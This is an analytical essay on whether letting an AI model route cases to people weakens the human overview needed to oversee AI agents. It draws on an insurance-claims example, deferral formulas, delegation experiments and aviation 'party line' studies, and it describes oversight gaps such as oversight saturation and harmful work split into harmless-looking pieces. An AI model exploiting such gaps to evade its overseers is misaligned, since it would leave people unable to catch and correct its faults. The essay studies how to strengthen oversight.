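# Whether machine allocation erodes the human overview needed to oversee AI agents

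## The argument and the terms it needs

In AI-led allocation, an AI model decides whether each case goes to a person or stays with the machine. Organisations have a good reason to want this, because people and models tend to do well on different cases, and a sensible division can raise team accuracy, the share of all cases that people and machine together decide correctly. One argument against the arrangement is that, even though it can raise team accuracy, people who see only what a model sends them lose their overview (roughly, their knowledge of the whole flow of cases) and therefore oversee the machine badly. The worry is most serious for AI agents, which carry out long series of actions on someone's behalf and often determine which of those actions a person sees. A widespread loss of overview might also contribute to gradual disempowerment, the hypothesised slow loss of human influence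 over society as AI replaces human participation, without any sudden takeover.

### A claims department

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a week. For each claim, a model estimates whether it or a clerk is more likely to decide correctly, then either decides the claim or passes it to a clerk. It decides 850 and passes on the 150 difficult ones, where papers are missing, liability is disputed, or the reported damage doesn't match that week's weather. The clerks decide these well, perhaps better than before because they have more time, but they never see the other 850.

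Now suppose the model gets 2 in 100 windscreen claims wrong, where a clerk would get 4 in 100 wrong. Sending windscreen claims to the model is then right, in the sense that each claim goes to whichever of the two is more likely to decide it correctly, given what anyone could know when it came in. But while the clerks' mistakes would be scattered, the model's are all small underpayments to customers of one chain of garages, because it misses a surcharge that the chain sometimes prints on the second page of its invoices. A clerk working through a mixed pile might have been complaining about those invoices by the second week, but a clerk who sees only disputes and missing papers would not see the routine claims they come with.

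Asianet Newsable's *AI transforms insurance by cutting repetitive work, freeing up staff* relays a report by Get Covered, an insurance-technology firm, on an ordinary arrangement in which AI systems answer routine enquiries and transfer complex ones to licensed staff. The firm claims that such automation covers up to 80 per cent of repetitive customer contacts across the industry, a figure that should be treated with caution because it comes from a vendor. The firm presents it as a benefit that staff no longer spend their time on routine work. According to the argument about overview, this same change has a drawback.

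### Handling a case and deciding who handles it

Handling a case means deciding it or doing the work it calls for. Allocating (or routing) it means deciding who handles it or who receives which information about it. A machine can do one without the other. When someone pastes a letter into a chatbot for translation, the machine handles the letter, but she allocated it herself. In ride-hailing, software assigns the trips and people drive them, so the machine only allocates. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes these ride-hailing systems as one existing form of delegation from machines to people. The insurer's model both handles and allocates. Passing a single claim to a clerk because the clerk should do better on it is called deferral.

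Other writers make much the same distinction. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) separates how much work an AI should execute from how much it should lead and who keeps authority over consequential decisions. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) finds a similar distinction in older research on people and automation, including the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's view that high levels of automation and human control can coexist.

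The distinction matters because the argument is about allocation, and much automation involves no AI-led allocation. The insurer could have automated the same 850 claims with written rules, such as one giving the machine every windscreen claim under a certain sum. The clerks would still not see those claims, but they would know exactly which kinds they were not seeing. If a model instead routes each claim by a learned estimate of who will handle it better, the clerks cannot say where the boundary is, and it may move whenever someone retrains the model.

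Models allocate information as well as tasks. They sort an inbox, choose which alerts appear on a screen, or pick the few agent steps that a person has to approve. A manager may remain formally responsible for all 1,000 claims but read only the model's weekly digest. She then has the same tasks as before but much less information. Overview depends on information, and the allocation of tasks matters mainly because people get information by doing tasks. A clerk who has to decide a claim has to read it first, and may notice things in it that have nothing to do with the decision.

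### AI agents, oversight and overseers

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with little step-by-step instruction. An agent asked to fix a bug might read some files, change a few of them, run the tests, try again if they fail, and hand part of the job to a second agent. The term has no settled legal meaning. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act does not define it, and identifies agents by their ability to use tools by themselves, plan over several steps, act on their surroundings and adapt as they go. Some agents need a person to confirm every action, and others need no confirmation. The glossary in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as pursuing goals "with little to no human oversight". Taken literally, that would make an overseen agent almost a contradiction,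 so the phrase is better read as describing how little direction agents need.

The insurer's model is barely an agent, since it performs the same task on each claim and then stops, but the parallel is fairly direct. An agent's actions correspond to the claims, and escalation, the decision by an agent or monitoring software to bring an action to a person, corresponds to routing. The problem is harder with agents because claims are mostly independent of one another, whereas an agent's fortieth action may make sense only in light of its third.

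Oversight means monitoring an automated system while being able to notice faults, intervene and correct it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes the same elements in its definition and adds that oversight is deliberate, so an organisation has to assign it to someone and train them for it. The paper also distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting the AI-written report on one patient, from systemic oversight, such as a designer checking many reports for signs that the model's accuracy is drifting. The insurer's garage problem calls for systemic oversight.

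An overseer is a person responsible for oversight, whether or not that person also handles cases. Gaube and colleagues treat overseer as a role, and one person can fill several roles. A radiologist who uses a diagnostic system, sometimes overrides it and reports odd patterns to the developers is both a user and an overseer. An overseer may also handle no cases. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an examiner who checks the marks an AI system has given to student tests.

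Faas and colleagues also cite a list by Sterz and others of what an effective overseer must have: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, command of their own faculties, and the will to do the job properly. The argument about overview concerns only the knowledge, and could hold even if the overseer met the other three conditions.

### The argument in numbered premises

1. A model decides which cases, and which information, reach people.
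2. What reaches people is therefore a selected part of the whole.
3. People form their overview from what reaches them.
4. Some serious faults show only across cases, and in no single one.
5. Overseeing AI agents requires noticing such faults.

Conclusion: AI-led allocation weakens the oversight of AI agents, even when each routing decision is right.

The claim is that even a router that makes no mistakes erodes human overview, because overview depends on all the routing decisions together, not on whether each one is right. Improving the router would therefore not help, and might make things worse if a better router sends people fewer and more unusual cases.

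The numbered argument is easy to confuse with a related one about how working with agents affects the overseer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this work wears down the attention, judgement and skill that oversight requires. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents act faster than people can review and reviewers start approving by reflex. The numbered argument doesn't depend on the overseer being tired or deskilled, because even a fresh expert who receives 150 unusual claims cannot know what the other 850 look like. Mitchell and colleagues do touch on selection when they complain that developers build agents to show their workings on the agents' own terms, but this is not their main argument.

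"Weakens" also needs a comparison, and the argument doesn't yet include one. If the insurer has only enough clerks to read 150 claims a week, they will see 150 claims however those are chosen. We should then ask whether 150 claims picked by the model give a worse overview than 150 picked by a manager or at random. If the insurer used to employ enough clerks to read everything, the model has changed how many claims they see as well as which ones, and the loss is partly due to having fewer clerks.

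### The case for letting the machine allocate

People may not be good at deciding what to hand over. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that someone who delegates a decision usually doesn't know all the factors that bear on it, and so treats cases that look alike as the same. A clerk who chose which claims to handle herself would keep the ones that look difficult. Some claims that look easy are also difficult, and a model trained on thousands of outcomes may be able to identify them.

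Human attention is also limited. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, and recommends human decisions at chosen points, review in batches, and help from other AI systems. Tomašev and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests to check something stop really checking. Mitchell and colleagues want far more support for human overseers than they now get, but they too treat expert attention as scarce and want organisations to use it strategically. On this view, clerks who were sent all 1,000 claims would fall behind and start skimming, so they would still lack an overview. Oversight also costs money, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the cost can undermine the reason for deploying an agent, which is that it works by itself.

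Accuracy also matters to the people whose cases are being decided. If the insurer sends a windscreen claim to a clerk purely to keep the clerk familiar with such claims, that customer's risk of a wrong decision doubles from 2 in 100 to 4 in 100. The only benefit to the customer is that the insurer is slightly better informed. The trade looks much worse when the case is a scan for a brain haemorrhage.

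A defender of the model can add that the old overview was never all that good. Each clerk saw one desk's worth of claims and remembered the vivid ones. The model at least leaves a record of all 1,000, and anyone who thinks to ask can search it for underpayments by garage. (The argument's reply will be that somebody has to think to ask.)

None of this contradicts the numbered argument outright. Routing could both raise accuracy on the cases and lower the chance that anyone discovers a fault they share. The disagreement would then be about which effect is larger.

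### What would count for and against each premise

Whether a model does the deciding (premise 1) depends on how organisations set up their systems. Deployments where a learned estimate, or the agent itself, determines what a person sees would support the premise. It would fail where people set the points of intervention in advance, as the Singapore Consensus recommends, and the software only applies them. Many real systems probably mix the two.

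Premise 2, that people receive a selected part of the cases, nearly follows from premise 1, so the open question is how much that part differs from the whole. The premise would strongly support the argument if measurements showed large differences between the cases people see and the cases the machine keeps. It would add far less if the mix were similar, or if organisations routinely added an audit sample, meaning cases drawn at random for human review regardless of the model's confidence in them.

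The claim that people form their overview from what reaches them is trivially true if "what reaches them" includes every dashboard and monthly report. To matter to the argument, it has to mean that people learn things from the cases they meet that they don't learn from summaries. Experiments could help test this by showing some people the full flow of cases and others a selection, then asking both groups about the whole. If the people who saw a selection went wrong even after someone explained how it was made, premise 3 would look strong. It would look weak if they corrected for the selection, or if a decent summary made them as accurate as the people who saw everything.

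Premise 4 requires that some serious faults leave every individual case looking acceptable. Gaube and colleagues give unfairness between groups as something to monitor across many decisions rather than in individual ones. Tomašev and colleagues describe a deliberate version, in which someone splits a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces and the intent shows only once the results are combined. The premise would be weakened if such faults nearly always produced at least one case that looked suspicious by itself, because a router that sends suspicious cases to people would then catch the faults.

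Premise 5, that overseeing agents requires noticing these faults, seems the most open to dispute. Incident records would support it if they showed that overseers had approved a series of actions one at a time and missed a pattern that was plain in the full log. But monitoring software might find patterns across cases more reliably than any person, so that people would need only to act on its findings. Or people might oversee agents mainly by setting limits before the agents start. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) defends oversight of the conditions under which an agent acts, rather than of its individual outputs. The argument may still apply to this approach, because whoever sets the limits has to know which ones are needed, and presumably learns this partly by watching what agents do.

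An experiment could also test the conclusion directly, without settling every premise. The experimenter would give each overseer the same number of cases, vary only whether a model, a person or chance picked them, plant a fault that spans multiple cases, and count how many overseers found it. If overseers whose cases the model picked did as well as those whose cases were picked at random, the result would count against the argument, even if it didn't show where the mistake was.

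## What AI-led allocation does for team accuracy

The accuracy argument for letting a model allocate cases is that a person should decide those they are more likely than the model to get right, and the model should decide the rest. Online platforms already moderate content in roughly this way. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a model catching obviously prohibited posts and people handling the ambiguous ones, where common sense and knowledge of the culture help.

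### The deferral rule

Write $x$ for everything the system can see about a case, $h(x)$ for the probability that the person decides such a case correctly, and $m(x)$ for the probability that the model does. The deferral rule sends the case to the person if

$$h(x) > m(x)$$

and leaves it with the model if not. If the model puts a 70 per cent chance on its likeliest answer, and its probabilities are accurate, then $m(x)$ is 0.7. Designers can estimate $h(x)$ with a second model, trained on a record of which past cases people got right.

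The rule is what you get if you try to maximise team accuracy over $N$ cases:

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[r_i h_i + (1-r_i)\,m_i\right]$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if case $i$ goes to a person and 0 if the model keeps it. (Nalisnick and colleagues minimise the equivalent risk, $1 - A$.) Each $r_i$ appears in only one bracket, so nobody has to consider the cases together. Choosing the larger of $h_i$ and $m_i$ in every bracket maximises the sum. At the insurer, a windscreen claim with $m_i$ = 0.98 and $h_i$ = 0.96 stays with the model, and a disputed claim with $m_i$ = 0.70 and $h_i$ = 0.85 goes to a clerk.

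The formula leaves out what the clerks learn from the claims, because it treats $h_i$ and $m_i$ as fixed numbers that don't depend on which other cases anyone has seen. Suppose the insurer sends 50 extra windscreen claims to the clerks, who then notice the garage chain's odd invoices and get the model corrected. Under the formula, this adds one wrong decision (50 × 0.02) and no benefit, because the benefit comes later and on other claims. $A$ is also the same whether the errors fall on random customers or all on one chain's customers.

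One could add a term for what people learn, such as $\lambda L(r_1, \dots, r_N)$, where $L$ measures their knowledge of the whole flow and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy that knowledge is worth. But $L$ wouldn't split into a sum of separate terms for each case, since a tenth odd invoice means more to someone who has seen the other nine. The simple rule would no longer follow, and somebody would have to choose $\lambda$. None of the papers discussed in this section includes such a term.

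Part of the conflict between accuracy and overview comes from the notation, though, because setting $r_i$ to 1 means that the person both sees the case and decides it. A clerk could instead read a windscreen claim while the model's decision stood, which would take some of her time but wouldn't reduce accuracy. The formula therefore doesn't prevent overview if staff have time to spare, but most organisations would still have to divide their staff's attention between accuracy and overview.

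### People as poor allocators

The claim that machines allocate better than people became prominent through experiments that Fügener, Grahl and colleagues reported in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022). The figures here come from the 2019 manuscript, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, which they later extended with two further studies.

In Study 1, 449 people recruited online classified 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing among ten labels for each. Some participants worked alone. Others could press a button to hand any image to an AI, the image classifier GoogLeNet Inception v3. They knew its overall accuracy but did not see its answers, and they earned the same for a correct answer whoever gave it. In the remaining condition, which the paper calls inversion, the AI passed an image to the person whenever its confidence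 fell below 71.7 per cent, the average accuracy of the people who worked alone. This is a crude form of the deferral rule because it uses one average instead of the person's chance of being right on each image.

The AI alone got 77.0 per cent right and people alone about 72 per cent. When people could delegate to the AI, they reached 74.0 per cent, which was not significantly better than people alone and was worse than the AI alone. When the AI delegated to people, accuracy rose to 87.0 per cent. An allocator that always picked whichever party was going to be right would have reached 89.9 per cent, so even the AI's crude rule achieved more than three quarters of the possible gain over the AI alone. Only 3 of the 146 pairings of the AI with a person did worse than the AI alone, and accuracy stayed above 84 per cent for any threshold between 65 and 81 per cent.

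Fügener and colleagues attribute the difference to metaknowledge, the ability to judge which cases one can handle correctly. The AI had good metaknowledge, at least on average. Its confidence scores implied that it would get about 77 images right, and it got 77 right. People had it only for the easier images, which at least 70 per cent of people could classify. Among these, participants delegated the harder ones more often, as they should. Among the rest, they delegated more or less at random.

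Study 2 tested an alternative explanation, that people didn't know a good strategy or disliked using the AI. Its 453 new participants rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. In one condition, the researchers advised people to delegate every image they rated below 4. In another, the software did this automatically. Delegation rose from 13 per cent of images to about 34 per cent in both conditions, so people were quite willing to use the AI. Accuracy rose only from 74.8 per cent to 76.7 per cent with the advice and 77.5 per cent with enforcement, which is no better than the AI alone. People consistently delegated the images they felt unsure about, but on hard images their certainty was a poor indicator of whether they were right.

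Participants had some metaknowledge. When those in the baseline group kept an image and rated their certainty at 4, they were right 87 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent when they rated it at 1. Their self-assessment was useful across the whole set but failed on the difficult images, where delegation matters most. In Study 3, with 289 people, showing participants the correct answer and the AI's answer after every image did not noticeably change their accuracy or how often they delegated. The participants were online workers doing an unfamiliar task for about an hour, so these results are weak evidence about experienced workers, such as a claims clerk with ten years in the job. However, other research cited in the paper found that training improved metaknowledge only slightly.

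The AI's metaknowledge might fail on images unlike those it was trained on. Study 4 tested this with low-resolution versions of the photographs, on which the AI's accuracy fell to 54 per cent, against 48 per cent for people alone. Delegation by the AI still raised accuracy to about 63 per cent at the best threshold, and the combination beat both parties working alone at any threshold below 95 per cent. Blur is a fairly gentle test because it tends to lower a classifier's confidence. A fault that leaves confidence high, like the missed surcharge, would be a harder test.

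### A queue that nobody worked from

The design limits what the 87.0 per cent can tell us, because participants in the AI-delegates condition classified all 100 images, just like the people working alone. The researchers then calculated what the result would have been if the AI had kept the images it was confident about and used each person's answers only for the others. They did this, in Study 4 as well, to make sure that any difference came from the allocation and not from people behaving differently when they received a different set of images.

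Participants in these experiments saw every image, not only the delegated ones, so the reported accuracy assumes that someone who saw only those would have done equally well on them. The result is strong evidence that the AI's confidence was a good basis for dividing the work, but it doesn't show how seeing only their share would affect people.

Fügener and colleagues concede, in a sentence or two, that the arrangement "comes with a loss of human control", since the AI decides what to delegate and delegates to humans only when it needs help. Just before this, they suggest that the AI would be more of an assistant than a boss, clearing away distractions from the real work. At the insurer, those distractions would include the windscreen claims.

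### Delegation to real people

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, found only two earlier experiments on delegation by an AI, including Fügener's, and then ran one in which people did receive a filtered queue. Their 196 participants each labelled 20 distorted photographs. One part of the AI classified images and another predicted whether a person would classify them correctly, so for each image the AI could compare its own chance of being right with the person's, as the deferral rule requires. A control group received images drawn at random. Two other groups received only images that the AI had chosen to delegate, and the researchers told only one of these groups about the delegation.

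People got 67.1 per cent of the random images right. On the delegated images, they got 84.5 per cent right if they knew about the delegation and 83.7 per cent if they didn't. The AI would have got 60 per cent of these images right. Team accuracy was 80.0 per cent, against 75.8 per cent for the AI alone. The gain is smaller than Fügener's, but it came from people working on a selected set of images.

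The published figures imply that the AI delegated about one image in six and labelled the rest with roughly 79 per cent accuracy. Almost nine in ten of the team's remaining errors were therefore on images that the AI kept, so people were working on images that accounted for few of the mistakes. The routing wasn't at fault, because people would probably have done worse on most of the images the AI kept.

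Besides performance, Hemmer and colleagues measured satisfaction and self-efficacy, meaning people's confidence in their ability to do the task. Satisfaction was about 3.6 on a five-point scale in both delegation groups and 3.35 in the control group. One of the three satisfaction questions asked how satisfied people were with how much they had learned. This was the study's closest measure of overview, but it was a weak one, since people can be pleased with what they learned and still know nothing about the images they didn't see. The researchers didn't ask participants what the images assigned to the AI looked like or how often the AI got them wrong.

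The self-efficacy result is more suggestive. On a seven-point scale, the control group averaged 4.6, the group that knew about the delegation 5.3, and the group that didn't know 5.4. People who received images that suited them were more confident about "the task", and knowing that an AI had chosen the images made no measurable difference. They may have judged the task by the images they received without correcting for the selection, as premise 3 of the argument predicts. Or they may have taken "the task" to mean the 20 images they had just labelled, in which case their confidence was reasonable. Asking people to predict their score on a fresh random set would have distinguished between these explanations.

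The informed group also saw five images that the AI had kept and already labelled. But they saw four delegated images for every one that the AI kept, when the AI had actually kept about five for every one it delegated.

### Automating, assigning or assisting

Besides choosing whether a person or the AI decides, an organisation can let people decide with the AI's assessment in front of them. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), a working paper revised in August 2026, compared these options for fact-checking. Members of the public, who could search the web, judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without web access, and the researchers adjusted its probabilities so that, for example, 70 per cent of the statements it rated at 0.7 were true.

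The method depends on a curve, $V(x)$, which is the chance that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing that the AI puts the probability of its being true at $x$. If the AI decides alone, its chance of being right is $x$ or $1-x$, whichever is larger. The organisation should automate wherever that chance exceeds $V(x)$. This is the deferral rule, with the person's accuracy measured after they see the AI's assessment. A first round with 1,501 people provided the data for the curve. At $x$ = 0.5, where the AI is no better than chance, people were right 62 per cent of the time. When $x$ was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they did worse than they would have by copying the AI.

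In a second round, each person judged eight statements under each of several arrangements. The accuracies below are for the whole system, including the automated statements.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's assessment | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's assessment | 72.3% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides where it is confident, people decide the rest unaided | 74.7% |
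| The AI decides where it is confident, people decide the rest with its assessment | 74.9% |

Selective automation is the most accurate arrangement, but its advantage is much smaller than in the image experiments. Giving people AI help with the cases they receive adds almost nothing, presumably because the AI is unsure about those cases and its output is of little use. When people decide every case, even with AI help, accuracy is lower than when the AI decides alone. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mostly to people's overconfidence in their own information rather than distrust of the AI. They estimate that correcting the overconfidence would have raised people's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, and correcting the distrust by 0.1. This fits the metaknowledge finding fairly well. However, they note that earlier research found the reverse in professional radiologists, who showed little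 overconfidence but gave the AI's input too little weight, so poor self-assessment may be mainly a problem among amateurs.

Participants in the automated arrangements saw only the statements that the AI did not keep, so these were real filtered queues. However, eight statements are hardly enough to form an overall view. The paper measured accuracy and effort (time spent and use of outside sources). Like the Fügener and Hemmer experiments, it did not measure overview or anything comparable, such as situation awareness (people's grasp of what is going on around them).

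The model also cannot represent the kind of fault that overview is meant to catch. It assumes that statements are independent, so an error on one carries no information about the next, and the garage problem violates that assumption. According to a footnote, a designer can readjust the AI's probabilities if the data slowly shift, provided there is a sample of cases with both the AI's assessment and the truth. Somebody has to establish the truth for automated cases, so in practice, keeping the routing accurate requires people to look at some of the cases they would otherwise not see.

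### What the router cannot see

The deferral rule uses only the information the system has about a case, and people often have more. Nalisnick and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has cared for a patient for years, and they show that delegation makes poor use of such knowledge. The system must assign the case before the person has looked at it, so it can use only the person's average accuracy on cases that it can't tell apart.

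Suppose the model is right on 80 per cent of a certain kind of claim. A clerk is right on 95 per cent when she knows the garage and 60 per cent when she doesn't, and she knows it in half the cases. Her average is 77.5 per cent, so the rule sends all these claims to the model and accuracy is 80 per cent. If the router had data on which garages she knew, it would send her those claims and accuracy would reach 87.5 per cent. Each routing decision was right given the information available, and more training on the same data would not recover the missing 7.5 points.

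Designers can try to close the gap by modelling people more closely, but to predict exactly when the clerk will be right, the router would need to capture much of what she knows, and it could then more or less do without her.

The alternative is to combine a person's judgement with the model's on every case instead of choosing between them. Nalisnick and colleagues find that combination can use people's private knowledge without this difficulty, though it has statistical problems of its own. People must also look at every case, which would preserve their overview but give up most of the saving in labour.

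How much accuracy is at stake probably varies a lot between jobs. In the fact-checking experiment, people could search the web and GPT-4o could not, so they had access to information the AI lacked. Yet Agarwal and colleagues calculated that combining people's assessments with the AI's on every statement could achieve at most 75.3 per cent accuracy, barely above the 74.9 per cent that selective automation achieved. The loss from hidden knowledge was small there, but it would be surprising if it were equally small for the doctor.

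### Whether people still add accuracy

The classifiers in the image experiments are old, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Agarwal and colleagues therefore repeated their calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026, using high reasoning effort and web access. Instead of running a new experiment, they kept the curve $V(x)$ from the first round and replaced GPT-4o's assessments of 5,000 statements with Sol's. This assumes that people would respond to a given probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o.

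Sol alone agrees with the database's labels on 86.4 per cent of statements. The best arrangement still assigns 13.9 per cent of statements to people, down from 45.5 per cent with GPT-4o, but its predicted gain over full automation is only 0.4 percentage points, down from 2.3. If people decided every statement with Sol's assessment available, predicted accuracy would be 83.0 per cent, lower than Sol's alone.

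These figures may be biased in either direction. The researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the database and judged that the database was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If that held generally, Sol's real error rate would be nearer 5 per cent than 14. The sample is tiny, but the estimate of how much people add depends on the same labels, so it is uncertain too. The people were also amateurs who spent under a minute on each statement, and statements taken from Wikipedia suit a model that can search the web. With a current model, human input adds very little accuracy on this task, but the calculation doesn't establish whether that is true of work in which experienced people know things that never reach the system.

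With a smaller gain, people would still decide 139 of every 1,000 statements. They and Sol are about equally good on most of these, so the people's work would add only about four correct answers. This matters for the argument about overview because the organisation could let Sol decide all 1,000, have the same people read 139 drawn at random, and lose only those four correct answers.

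## What overview is and how people come by it

Having people read random cases, instead of the ones where they help most, may reduce accuracy only slightly. Whether it is worth doing depends on what they would learn and on whether people do learn such things from the cases they read.

Overview is knowledge of the whole flow of cases or actions, sufficient to notice patterns that no single case shows. How much knowledge is sufficient depends on the kind of pattern. A clerk may know an insurer's claims well enough to notice that storm payouts have doubled, but not well enough to notice small underpayments to one garage chain's customers. More precisely, a person has overview of a flow, with respect to a kind of fault, if her knowledge of the flow would lead her to notice such a fault in reasonable time, without a hint about where to look and without constantly reporting faults that aren't there.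 Overview therefore comes in degrees, and a person can have it for some kinds of fault but not others.

### Situation awareness

The established idea nearest to overview is situation awareness. Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, defined it in 1988 as perceiving the elements of one's surroundings, understanding what they mean and predicting their state in the near future. Researchers commonly treat these as three levels. *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (Senaratne, Tian and colleagues, 2025) applies them to people who work with robots.

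At the insurer, perception might mean knowing that 200 of last week's claims were for windscreens and that the model paid nearly all of them in full. Comprehension would be realising that a run of slightly low payments to one chain's customers is odd, and projection would be expecting more such payments as the chain opens branches. Overview is roughly perception and comprehension of the whole flow of cases. Projection helps too, since someone who knows what to expect next week is more likely to notice when something is different.

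Endsley's definition is usually applied to one place over a short time. A captain can be fully aware of her own flight and know little about the rest of the day's traffic. Likewise, the clerks may understand every disputed claim they receive, but they have no ordinary payments to compare them with, so an underpayment would not look odd to them.

Researchers often measure situation awareness by freezing a simulation at random moments, asking people what is going on, and comparing their answers with the truth. They also ask people to rate their own awareness afterwards, but Senaratne and colleagues warn that such ratings suffer from faulty recall and depend on what each person imagines full awareness to be. An experimenter could measure overview similarly, by stopping clerks on a Thursday and asking what share of last week's claims were for windscreens. But the questions would redirect attention,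 as they are known to do in the freezing method. A clerk asked about garages on Monday will look at garages on Tuesday, so planting a fault and waiting to see whether the clerk notices is probably the better test.

### Skill, vigilance and access to records

The best-known worry about automation concerns human operators' skill rather than their overview. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, including taking over when the machine fails. Operators who rarely control the plant by hand lose the skill they need to take over. The most successful automation may therefore require the most spending on training.

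Bainbridge's main concern is skill at single cases, which also matters for the overseers of AI agents, as a later section describes. A clerk who has lost her skill at windscreen claims would decide one badly if it reached her, whereas a clerk who only lacks overview may decide every claim she sees perfectly. The remedies also differ, because practice on old claims would maintain a clerk's skill but teach her nothing about what came in this week. Bainbridge came close to describing overview in remarking that operators would come into the control room a quarter or half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. These operators already had the skill and were catching up on the state of the plant.

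Vigilance is the ability to keep paying attention while very little happens. Bainbridge cited research suggesting that even motivated people can't keep it up for much more than half an hour. The clerks don't have this problem, since their 150 difficult claims keep them busy. But even with perfect attention, they wouldn't see the invoices that they never receive.

A record adds to what people know only if someone reads it, so having access to records is not the same as having overview. Access is easy to mistake for overview because organisations can demonstrate it to an auditor.

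### Four people at the insurer

A reviewer might have access to the log of every claim but read only the 150 that the model routes to her. Nothing in those claims would prompt her to sort payments by garage, so she would lack overview of this fault. Her access to the log would still be valuable, because if she came to suspect the fault, she could prove it sooner.

A manager who watches a dashboard and reads no claims is harder to classify. She may spot the fault before any clerk could if the dashboard shows payments by garage chain, but she has almost no chance if it shows only the average payment for each type of claim. Four underpayments of £15 each among 200 windscreen claims in a week would lower that average by only 30 pence. Her overview is limited to what somebody thought to chart, though this may be a lot.

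Suppose ten reviewers each read a random tenth of the 1,000 claims. They would all know what an ordinary claim looks like, which the clerks in the original example do not. But with four underpayments a week, each reviewer has only about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing two in the same week, although the group sees all four. Senaratne and colleagues distinguish an individual's awareness from the combined awareness of a team. Similarly, each reviewer here has overview of common faults, and the group could also have overview of rarer ones if its members share what they find. If they don't, the group has little more overview than each member does.

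The last person watches all 1,000 claims scroll past on a screen and manages to read forty. He has more information than any of the others, but possibly the least overview. He reads whatever catches his attention, probably claims that look vivid or happen to be at the top, and nobody could say afterwards which ones he took in. His case suggests that showing people more is not enough to restore overview.

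### Overhearing other people's messages

Incidental information is what people learn from cases or messages that were not addressed to them. Aviation researchers have studied it under the name "party line". Every pilot tuned to an air traffic controller's radio frequency can hear what the controller and the other pilots say to one another. Datalink replaces speech with digital messages that go only to the aircraft they concern.

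There were good arguments for sending messages to pilots by datalink instead of voice radio. In *Identification of Important "Party Line" Information Elements*, Midkiff and Hansman (1992) note that a quarter of the more than 14,000 reports to the American aviation safety reporting system in 1985 and 1986 involved problems in passing information between air and ground. Digital messages don't block one another on a crowded channel, and a crew can reread them. The worry was that pilots would no longer overhear exchanges with other aircraft. Midkiff and Hansman recorded the radio traffic around 20 flights, mostly in the Chicago area, and found that about 90 per cent of exchanges contained something the crew might conceivably have used. They treat this as an upper limit, since normally only a small fraction is relevant to a particular aircraft.

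Pilots valued it highly. Midkiff and Hansman sent questionnaires to 1,500 American Airlines crew members and got 184 back. On a scale from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), all but three of the overheard items scored above the midpoint, and windshear (a sudden change of wind) on the final approach scored highest. For a larger survey, reported in *Preliminary Analysis of Pilot Ratings of "Party Line" Information Importance*, Pritchett and Hansman sent 4,375 questionnaires to private, commuter, airline and military pilots and received over 715 replies. Hansman, Pritchett and Midkiff (1995) report in *'Party Line' Information Use Studies and Implications for ATC Datalink Communications* that 42 per cent of the importance ratings in the later survey were "critical" and another 28 per cent were one step below.

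Pritchett and Hansman also asked pilots what the "Big Picture" meant to them. The most common answer was knowing where other aircraft were, followed by the weather and then by being able to predict events and plan ahead. This third answer is very close to Endsley's third level. Only a minority of pilots replied, and an accident involving an aircraft on a Los Angeles runway during the first survey may have raised the ratings for runway hazards. Pilots may also be mistaken about what information they use.

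### What crews used and what they missed

Midkiff and Hansman then tested this in a full-motion flight simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. Seven two-person airline crews flew three legs between Los Angeles, San Francisco and Sacramento. The researchers took nine items that pilots had rated as important and scripted them into the background radio traffic, so that a crew that understood what it overheard would have a reason to respond. They scored each crew from video, cockpit conversation, switch positions and flight data. Technical problems reduced the number of crews to six for some events.

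| What the crew could overhear | Missed it | Noticed, took no action | Acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of windshear on the approach | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Long delays for other aircraft in the holding pattern | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Turbulence ahead | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| An aircraft not acknowledging an order to stop at a taxiway crossing | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| An aircraft slow to leave the runway they were to land on | 0 | 7 | 0 |
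| A crossing aircraft that could not see them as they climbed | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| A turn that the controller gave to the aircraft behind but not to them | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| A light aircraft heading for their holding pattern | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| An aircraft crossing the runway during their take-off | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In total, crews noticed the item in 45 of 60 cases and acted in 19. Those who noticed without acting often discussed the problem or prepared for it. People evidently learn useful things from messages meant for others, and sometimes change their plans as a result. When crews heard the delays that other aircraft were getting, most decided to divert to another airport at once.

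But they missed some of what they had called important. Aircraft crossing the active runway came third in the survey, yet none of the six crews noticed this while setting power for take-off. Most also missed the light aircraft while working out their fuel and where to divert. Midkiff and Hansman attribute this to workload, which is plausible, but they didn't present the same event under high and low workload, so the kind of event might explain some of the difference. The crews could hear everything but, like the man with 1,000 claims on his screen, could attend to only part of it.

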